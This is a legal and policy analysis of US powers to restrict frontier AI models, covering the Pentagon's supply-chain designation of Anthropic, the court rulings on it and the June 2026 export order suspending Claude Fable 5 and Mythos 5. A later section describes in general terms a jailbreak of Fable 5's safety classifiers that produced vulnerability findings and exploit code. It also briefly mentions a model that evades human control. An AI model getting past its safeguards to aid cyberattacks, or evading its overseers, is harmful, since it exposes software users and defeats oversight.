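No general US law requires a permit to train or release a frontier model, so American regulators have no such permit to withdraw. China does make providers of public chatbots file with the authorities. Existing US permits cover some products that contain AI. The FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use it by May 2024, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a report in favour of approval rules for frontier AI. If a frontier model ran inside such a device, the FDA could take the device off the market, but it could not stop the developer from offering the same model as a chatbot. Local permits for a data centre cover the building and its effects, not what a model can do.

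The executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 set up a voluntary framework in which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) notes that section 3(c) disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* adds that the order contains no penalty for opting out and no authority to delay or block a release.

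The White House finalised its framework for testing AI models in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Which models the framework covers is one of the points still unclear, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

The Center for American Progress nevertheless criticizes the result as a de facto licensing regime, and the Cato Institute calls it "a licensing system in disguise". Both are describing the pressure on developers, and they may well be right about that, but the result is legally very different from licensing. A developer makes no application that an official could refuse, has no duty to submit evidence, and breaks no permit condition if it releases a model without taking part.

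### Whether frontier AI should need a permit

The main argument for a permit is that the regulator would have evidence before deciding whether to suspend a model. Anderljung and colleagues doubt that self-regulation will be enough and suggest licensing the deployment of frontier models, and potentially their development. They want developers to test for dangerous capabilities, bring in outside experts and repeat the assessment when new information emerges. If a permit required those steps, a regulator that learned of a new way to bypass a model's safeguards could check it against the developer's test results. It could also suspend the permit for a missing or misleading assessment, as California did with Cruise, without first proving that the model was dangerous.

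Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that drug companies and AI companies both test their own products, but drug companies do so under a framework that the FDA sets, while AI companies test in private.

It is less clear what safety tests should measure for frontier models than for aircraft or drugs. Engineers know what load a wing must bear, and researchers running a drug trial can count the patients who get worse. The Cato Institute objects that nobody knows what made the models withheld in 2026 too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. Anderljung and colleagues concede that their own definition of frontier AI is too imprecise for regulation and that several of the practices they recommend are still at an early stage. Lacking a measure of safety matters more under a permit system than under an ordinary power to issue stop orders, because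 a permit applicant has to prove safety. If no test can prove it, the regulator must either refuse everyone or approve models on evidence it knows to be weak. *Certified Safe* supports approval rules but recommends further preparatory work before a regulator applies them to frontier models.

Another objection is regulatory capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Hatheway writes that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies building them, and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go into the private sector. An agency would have to recruit from those companies or rely on their advice. The Cato Institute also fears that officials would use approvals to punish companies that are out of political favour. It considers this risk especially serious for a product that can create expressive content.

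Delay is the easiest of these problems to reduce. A year-long review could outlast a model's commercial life. Developers also modify models after release, so a rule like California's on amendments could lead to constant applications. Congress could adopt the 30-day rule used for drug trials and let a release proceed unless the regulator objected within that time. That would limit the delay but return much of the burden to the regulator, which would have a month to find a problem the developer might have missed.

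The Cato Institute opposes pre-approval but thinks a process set up by Congress would be better in some respects than the informal one. Officials would have to publish their reasons, and companies could appeal.

A permit to train would be harder to design than a permit to release. A reactor's builder can submit calculations for other engineers to check before construction starts, but an AI developer cannot reliably calculate before training which dangerous abilities a model will have. The developer can describe its data, computing power and security. The regulator would probably have to grant the permit based on that description and a promise to test the model during training, and could suspend the permit if the tests went badly.

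## Public purchasing and local control of police technology

Governments need far less legal authority to limit what they buy and use than to regulate private companies. A city can forbid its police to use a tool, and a ministry can decline to buy one, without showing that the tool breaks a law or has harmed anyone. These decisions restrict the government's own staff, and companies have no general right to sell to a government. American courts still cite *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.*, a 1940 Supreme Court case, for the executive's broad freedom to choose its suppliers.

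A government that decides not to buy a product leaves the seller free to keep making it and to sell it to everyone else. Legal disputes tend to begin when a government uses its position as a customer to affect those other sales.

### San Francisco and Portland

In May 2019 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, voted to ban city departments from using face recognition. Eight of the eleven supervisors voted in favour and one against, according to My TechDecisions. The ordinance added chapter 19B to the city's Administrative Code.

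Section 19B.2(d) of the San Francisco Administrative Code makes it unlawful for any department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" face recognition technology. The definition covers any automated or semi-automated process that helps identify or verify a person by their face. The ban applies without proof that a particular system is inaccurate or that an officer has misused it. It also applies "notwithstanding" the rest of the chapter, so a department cannot avoid it through the approval procedure for other tools.

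That procedure covers surveillance technology in general. According to the Tenth Amendment Center, an advocacy group, the 2019 law required a department to get the Board's approval before taking steps such as seeking funds for a tool, acquiring or borrowing one even at no cost, or using one in a way that an approved policy does not describe. The Board approves each policy by ordinance, so the department had to make its case in public before it started.

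San Francisco departments can act without approval in "exigent circumstances", which the code defines as an emergency involving imminent danger of death or serious physical injury. The emergency allows a department to use the tool, whereas under California's driverless-car rules the regulator may need to show an imminent hazard to stop a car at once. The department must also report afterwards, and the San Francisco Police Department has published such reports, including one about the civil unrest of May 2020.

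The chapter applies only to city departments. The District Attorney and the Sheriff are exempt when they investigate or prosecute, if they certify in writing that they need the specific technology, according to the text in JCLU's *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2020). The face recognition ban also does not cover private firms or federally regulated facilities at the airport and port. My TechDecisions noted that police could still use footage from a private citizen's camera in a criminal investigation.

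People enforce the chapter by suing the city. A later amendment, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition, Retention, and Use of Surveillance Technology*, weakened enforcement by ruling out legal relief if the city fixes an alleged violation in time after receiving notice. It also let departments acquire and keep some products containing face recognition, under conditions. A strict ban on possession had been awkward because many smartphones unlock by recognising their owner's face.

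The police used to need the Board's approval before using a new tool. They may now use one for up to a year before they send the Board a policy, and may continue after that unless the Board votes to disapprove it. The ban on face recognition is still in the code.

Portland, Oregon, went further in September 2020, passing one ordinance for its own bureaus and another that bars private businesses from using face recognition in places open to the public, such as shops and restaurants. People whom a business scans unlawfully can sue it for damages. The second ordinance regulates private conduct, so Portland had to rely on a power to regulate businesses rather than on its control over its own staff. This ordinance restricts only the use of face recognition in certain places in the city, so a company can still develop a system in Portland and sell it elsewhere.

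A city council could adopt San Francisco's wording for frontier models without any evidence of what the models can do. City employees would have to stop using the models, and the developers would lose the city as a customer.

### DeepSeek on government devices

National and state governments have the same power. After DeepSeek became popular in January 2025, many banned it from official devices within weeks. In Australia, the head of the Home Affairs department issued a mandatory direction under the government's protective security framework, which sets security rules for federal agencies. In Virginia, Governor Glenn Youngkin used an executive order. Both measures cover official devices and systems, and neither required a new statute. A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in February 2025 would have required US federal agencies to remove the app.

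Unlike Italy's privacy authority, Australia and Virginia did not have to accuse DeepSeek of breaking any law. Their bans are also much narrower than Italy's, since officials in both places can still use DeepSeek on their private phones.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the US government tried to use its purchasing power much more aggressively, against the American developer Anthropic. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

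According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic's usage policy for the department had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the department demanded a contract term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that lawmakers had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind.

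On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk if it refused, which would bar its products from certain government contracts. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

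Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, in a social media post, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Department of War six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

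The formal designations followed on 3 March under two statutes. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code allows the Secretary to exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems, such as those used in intelligence or weapons. The department used section 4713 of title 41, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, to bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) calls this the first such designation of an American company.

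Agencies acted before the paperwork was issued. On the day of the President's post, the office that manages federal personnel blocked access to Claude, and the government's central purchasing agency suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform. The following day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use Claude. A government can clearly stop its own use of a model within hours, but the courts took much longer to address whether it may do so lawfully, and on what grounds.

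### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because, as Lawfare explained, challenges under section 4713 must go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The challenge to section 3252 and to the two social media orders went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. She provisionally blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August.

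Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function into it, or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as directed at covert acts, not at a supplier that openly insists on a contract term, even if officials find it stubborn or no longer trust it. She also found that the department had skipped required steps. The Secretary must determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available and must tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth asserted that there were none, but the department's file contained no discussion of any. The department's intelligence under secretary should have provided the risk assessment, but Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract, provided it instead.

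Michael's four-page memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access a model once the department has installed it, and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin answered that the department tests each new model and decides when to install it, so no emergency excused the government from hearing the company first. She held that the government had denied Anthropic due process, the constitutional right to notice and a chance to respond.

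Her main constitutional finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, which the First Amendment generally forbids. Both social media posts attacked Anthropic's ideology, and Michael's memorandum said that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government had to prove that it would have done the same without the public criticism. It failed to do so, partly because the same restrictions had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude and granted the company a high security clearance. The day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

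The government also argued that it had merely acted as a customer. Courts give the government more room to react to the speech of its own employees and contractors, weighing the speaker's rights against the government's interest in running its operations well. Lin held that this lenient test covers "contractual" power, such as ending a contract or refusing to award one. She viewed permanently barring a company from every agency and ordering private firms to shun it as "sovereign" power, the kind a state uses to regulate. She added that the government would lose under the lenient test too.

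The ruling leaves intact the ordinary power to decide whether to buy a product. Lin wrote that the department may choose whichever AI vendor it likes, and her relief does not stop it from lawfully ending its contracts with Anthropic. She also rejected the claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers simply by telling agencies to stop using a product. The orders failed because of their motive and the lack of any hearing. Hegseth's ban on contractors failed for those reasons and because, as the government conceded, no statute authorised it.

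### The Washington ruling

The Washington court, by contrast, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under section 4713 while the case was pending. It weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial control of military technology during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

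Section 3252 refers to an adversary, but section 4713 covers any person who may "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority took "manipulate" to mean arrange, operate or control, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, the section can cover a supplier that has no bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that it would add more.

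Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, and the two decisions are compatible on the statutes but harder to reconcile on the Constitution. Both courts considered whether the government had retaliated against Anthropic and denied it a fair process, and they reached opposite conclusions about designations that Hegseth made on the same day. This may be partly because Lin was also judging the President's order and the ban on contractors' private dealings, which made the punishment much broader and its purpose easier to see. The courts also disagreed about the missing procedural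 steps. The Washington majority treated them as harmless because they would not have changed Hegseth's decision, while Lin thought he might have decided differently if he had known more.

The section 4713 designation remains in force, but the section 3252 designation does not. Contractors must still keep Anthropic's products out of covered defence work, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, but the ruling does not bar the company from the rest of the federal government. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because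 the full court had reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Purchasing power against a dangerous model

Even on the Washington court's broad reading, the designation does not stop Anthropic from training a model, using it internally or selling it to a bank. When the government wanted to restrict access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it used export control law.

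The trigger is also a poor fit because both supply-chain statutes protect the government's own systems. A model that helps a stranger make a biological weapon but does everything the department asks poses no obvious risk to those systems. The department might try to designate the maker of a model that evades human control, but both statutes were written to address people who tamper with products, and neither clearly covers a model that misbehaves on its own. In the one case so far against an American developer, the department objected to safety restrictions. If the Washington ruling stands, a developer that builds limits into its models takes on a legal risk that a more compliant competitor avoids.

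A large customer may not need the legal power to forbid something if losing its business would harm the developer enough. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred alarmed business customers contacted the company. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration, although that work was unrelated to defence. A smaller developer with fewer other customers might have given in to this pressure.

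Much of that pressure came from measures the government had no right to take. The agreement with the department was worth at most $200 million over two years, a small part of the loss Anthropic feared. Most of the damage would have come through other companies, and Hegseth's order to those companies had no statutory basis. The surviving designation covers a narrower market but could still be expensive. The pressure also failed to make Anthropic drop either restriction.

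In the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the institute, argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but cannot become part of military systems while keeping a veto over lawful operations. That is a good argument for letting the department choose another supplier. Anthropic's lawyer accepted this in May, telling the Washington court that the government could decline to buy a model that failed to meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Thayer's argument does not support giving the department a say in what the company sells to others.

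A government could buy only from developers that test their models for dangerous abilities or agree to pause training when a test goes badly. Hegseth had already ordered that every contract for AI services include the "any lawful use" term, so the department knows how to set standard conditions. Developers that wanted the business would have a reason to comply during training, before most of the powers considered so far can apply. But a developer could refuse the contract, and one keeping a model for internal use would have nothing to sell. If a developer signed and then broke its promise, the government could end the contract and perhaps claim damages, but the training run could continue.

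## The export control order against Anthropic in June 2026

The supply-chain designation left Anthropic free to sell Claude to anyone outside covered defence work. In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued a much broader order, and for two weeks no customer anywhere could use the company's two newest models. No other government order is known to have taken a frontier model off the market worldwide.

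### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in its Project Glasswing, for defensive cybersecurity.

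Amazon researchers found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"), and their report reached the government. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the administration tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, and the export control letter followed when that failed.

Anthropic received the letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Lutnick required the company to obtain a licence before exporting either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The term "foreign person" broadly covers people who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents, and organisations incorporated outside the United States. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction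 was necessary.

The order allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans, but the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. It kept its other models running. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic mentions no deadline and says only that the order took effect immediately.

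On Sunday 14 June more than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives asked the administration to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. They argued that the ban had taken the best models away from the people who find and fix software flaws. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department the next day.

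Lutnick granted partial relief in a second letter on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes its terms: Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to those organisations' foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The export controls on Fable 5 remained. Mythos 5 returned first despite having weaker safeguards. Its users were a short list of organisations that officials could approve by name, while Fable 5's users were the general public.

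A third letter, on 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models after eighteen days. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

### The powers Lutnick cited

BIS runs export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations. It usually controls a product by publishing a rule that binds every exporter. It can act more quickly by privately telling one company, in an "is-informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a given export. BIS has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

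The first commentators had to guess which power Lutnick had used. Just Security described the authority to issue letters about weapons of mass destruction, but the letter itself, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, gave different grounds. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds.

The first is section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the 2018 Act, which authorises the department to set interim controls on "emerging or foundational" technologies essential to national security. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817(b)(2)(B) before identifying the two models as an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). If it had not, they asked on what basis it claimed authority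 to bypass that process.

Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that there had been no interagency review. He said none was required because is-informed letters do not need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications do (S&P Global, 2026). That may be right about is-informed letters in general, but it does not settle whether the statute requires a process before the Commerce Department may treat something as an emerging technology. The public had no notice of this decision until Anthropic announced it.

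The second ground is section 744.22(b) of the regulations. It allows BIS to require a licence for any item that the regulations cover if the agency finds an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will use the item or obtain it by "diversion". The government can therefore act early, because BIS does not have to show that a foreign intelligence service has obtained the item or harmed anyone with it.

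### A rule about spies, applied to everyone

Section 744.22 concerns the military intelligence services of specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick's letter covered foreign nationals of every country, including a Canadian accountant and a Danish student in Ohio. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

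The government could probably best defend this breadth by relying on the word "diversion". A Chinese or Russian intelligence officer could open an account in another country under a false name. If Anthropic could not distinguish Canadian users from American ones, it would be unlikely to identify the officer, and a ban limited to the named countries would not prevent this access. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis, but regards a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds as unprecedented.

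The diversion argument also applies to nearly any American software, since an intelligence officer can buy it through a foreign front company. The same reasoning would let BIS turn a rule about particular users into a worldwide licensing rule for almost anything useful to those users. A court might accept that for an exceptionally dangerous product, but it would expect the department to explain why this product was exceptional, and the letter contains no such explanation.

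Section 744.22(b) also applies only to items already subject to the export regulations, and it is unclear whether a model is one. The regulations cover commodities, software and technology, and they define technology as information for developing, producing or using some other item. Mayer Brown points out that the letter does not identify that other item. The firm thinks this may be the first time the department has treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

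### The lapsed control on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS had written a control for model weights, the part of a model that export law applies to most easily. The AI Diffusion Rule added entry 4E091 to the control list for the weights of closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with 10^26 or more operations. According to JD Supra, the rule required a licence to export these weights anywhere in the world.

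BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it, but did not formally rescind it until November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Two other sources give earlier dates for the rescission. Rozenshtein wrote that President Trump rescinded the rule immediately on returning to office, and the Harvard Law Review essay dates the rescission to May 2025.

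So the entry had not been repealed when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, but he did not use it. Reviving it against one company would have been awkward after the administration had said the rule stifled innovation. It also would not have reached ordinary users. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including, as Rozenshtein observed, some of the researchers needed to fix whatever worried the government.

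### Whether using a model is an export

To keep ordinary users away from Fable 5, the department had to treat access to a running model as an export. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists the transactions that the letter covered, including sending a model out of the United States, moving it from one foreign country to another, and releasing it to a foreign person in the United States.

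The last of these is a deemed export. Under section 734.13(b), releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. For example, an engineer who shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese colleague in California is treated as having exported them to China.

The legal question is whether giving someone access to a chatbot "releases" its technology. BIS said in a 2016 rule that a release must reveal the technology, and that briefly seeing an item or having potential access to it may not do so. Fable 5 users see the model's answers, while its weights, architecture and source code stay on the server. The Harvard Law Review essay therefore calls the government's reading "a considerable stretch" and concludes that if access is not a release, the department had no authority to restrict foreign users inside the United States.

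The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities without seeing its weights. In distillation, someone sends a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories do this, and the government could cite those complaints against the company.

The essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer runs a translated version called object code, which people mostly cannot. The deemed export rule does not cover object code, even though an expert can work back from it to something like the source, slowly and imperfectly. A foreign national in Texas may therefore receive a complete working copy of a controlled program without a deemed export, and a chatbot user receives much less.

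This argument is strong for foreigners in the United States but weaker for users abroad, because the exclusion is part of the deemed export rule, and sending object code out of the country can still be an export. The closer comparison for users abroad is cloud computing, in which a customer uses software or hardware on somebody else's machines. Companies concluded from opinions BIS published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. According to Mayer Brown, the opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

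Rozenshtein suggested a different theory, in which the controlled technology is the model's answer. If Fable 5 wrote information necessary to develop or use a controlled cyberattack tool, that information might count as technology, and the user would clearly have received it. This theory avoids the argument about release. But it would support a ban on certain answers, and the letter named the two models without mentioning outputs. To justify a ban on all foreign access this way, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers. Rozenshtein noted that the two sides disagreed about whether the filters could do this.

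The regulations also contain an exception for published software, which the Harvard Law Review essay considers a plausible defense for Anthropic. If everyone who uses Fable 5 receives a release of the model, then Anthropic arguably published it to the world on 9 June. The department could answer that customers get only answers, not a copy they could pass on, but that would come very close to admitting that they do not receive the model. The exception would not help with Mythos 5, which the company never offered to the public.

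A broader argument for the government rests on the purpose of export controls. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) presents the government's position that the controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model, which has civilian and military uses, is the kind of item they were designed for. This is a fair account of the system's purpose, but it does not establish that every use of a controlled item is an export, which the statute and regulations leave uncertain.

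### What Congress and BIS have done about remote access

Five months before the letter, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their export, reexport and transfer. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (Wise, 2026) describes the bill's target as Chinese companies that rent computing power in offshore data centres because they cannot buy the chips. The vote on 12 January 2026 was 369 to 22, and the bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee (The Lobby News, *Remote Access Security Act*).

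The Senate had still not passed the bill in mid-November, when The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) described it only as having passed the House. The bill lapses if it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, though parts of the idea may survive in the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers have circulated language for the defence bill that would ban remote access from China to the most advanced chips.

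Critics of the June order treat the House's passage of a bill giving BIS power over remote access as an admission that BIS did not already have it. Courts are usually cautious about this kind of inference, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt, and one chamber in 2026 cannot determine what the whole Congress meant in 2018. The conduct of BIS is stronger evidence for the critics. WilmerHale reports that the bureau had lobbied for the bill, apparently because it believed it needed the new authority.

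The bureau has since moved away from that position. In November 2026 it issued an interim rule on remote access to advanced chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a licence when they know that chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that supplies more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. BIS may also extend the requirement to a particular company by letter. It maintains that supplying such computing power has been unlawful since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), though many firms did so openly.

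If courts accept the November rule, the old opinions on cloud services will carry less weight, and the department will find it easier to argue that its powers cover remote use. Unlike the June order, though, the rule attaches conditions to chips that someone has exported or wants to export, and BIS often controls how buyers use exported products. Fable 5 stayed on servers that Anthropic controlled. The rule does not mention access to models, and even the Remote Access Security Act would cover only items that the export regulations already control, so BIS would first have to establish that a model is one of them.

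### The evidence for the order

The two sides agree broadly on what happened in the jailbreak but disagree about how much it mattered. Amazon's researchers used prompts that led Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The company said it had seen a demonstration that turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. It added that nobody had reported a jailbreak that led to a harmful result, and that no tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

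Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Three that it describes as less capable, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. If those results are right, an attacker without access to Fable 5 could have used other models to do everything the report showed Fable 5 could do.

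David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI official, gave a much graver account, which Rozenshtein quotes. He described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" and said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said Anthropic refused because it put its consumer product ahead of safety. The official who spoke to Axios gave another reason for the order, saying that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

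These reasons imply different conditions for ending the restriction. If the problem was the bypass, the restriction should have ended once Anthropic fixed it. If the government needed time to protect its own systems, the restriction should have lasted until those systems were protected, even if Anthropic fixed the bypass sooner.

At the July hearing, Kessler declined to confirm or deny a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

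That answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, which says that the center's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the company improved them, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The center could have reached that view after 12 June, or it could have thought the safeguards were strong and still found one gap alarming. The government has not published an assessment that would settle the matter.

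Anthropic's evidence is limited because the company ran the tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake. But it named the models and described the results, so others with Amazon's report could check them. Anthropic also concedes that Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and nearly all human experts. This supports the government's position, since officials feared that one bypass might lead to a broader one, and the capability they were worried about was real.

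On the published evidence, the case for recalling Fable 5 over this particular jailbreak is weak. The way the dispute ended also suggests this. The government lifted its controls after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also rejects harmless coding requests more often. A fix that narrow would not have addressed a general fear of what the underlying model could do.

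### The threat of another letter

In the 26 June letter, Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed, and to alter the list of approved organisations "at any time". Under the final letter, Commerce may still reconsider and reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic fails "to adhere to its commitments".

According to Spencer Fane, that letter commits Anthropic to detecting and addressing security risks, working with the government on standards for current and future releases, and reporting malicious activity. In its announcement, Anthropic also promises to give government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, as well as computing power for official testing. The letter contains no criteria for reimposing the controls and does not offer Anthropic notice, a hearing or an appeal.

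Officials have since suggested that they could use the power against other developers too. When a member of the committee asked Kessler in July whether the government could compel the next frontier laboratory to cooperate, Kessler answered that BIS has "tools at our disposal" for restricting models whose developers stray from the President's voluntary June framework, and that companies now know this. Although no statute required his approval, Lutnick wrote when announcing Fable 5's return that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it (quoted in Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

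A developer planning a release cannot tell from any of this what would prompt a letter. The House members had asked in June which standards the department applied, whether it had tested every comparable model against them, and whether others would receive the same treatment. Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly route, in which BIS would identify the technical features that worry it and then publish a control under 0Y521, a holding category on its list. Every developer could then see the threshold, and treatment would be more equal, but the entry would not settle whether a chatbot's users receive an export.

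### Why everyone lost access

The June order is a partial counterexample to the claim that no power can stop a frontier model before it causes harm. The government acted three days after launch, without a reported injury, a court order or an interagency review, and Anthropic obeyed within hours. The government could apparently have sent the same letter before launch, since the stated trigger does not depend on a model being on sale. This does not establish that the order was lawful. The government withdrew the controls a week after a customer sued, before any court had ruled on them.

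The worldwide shutdown also depended on Anthropic not knowing which of its users were American. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, whom Anthropic could not distinguish from other users there. A developer that checked passports or residence documents at sign-up could have obeyed the same order and kept serving American citizens and permanent residents, including any who wanted to use the model to attack a hospital's computers. Developers now have a commercial reason to build such checks, and each one that does so makes the next export order less effective at stopping a model.

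An order that banned only users connected to military intelligence in the countries that section 744.22 covers would have been easier to defend, because it would at least have matched the provision Lutnick cited. Anthropic might have been able to comply without closing Fable 5 to everyone. The worldwide shutdown came from extending the order to every foreign national and every use of the models, the two parts with the weakest basis in the text of export law.

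## Other US federal powers and informal requests

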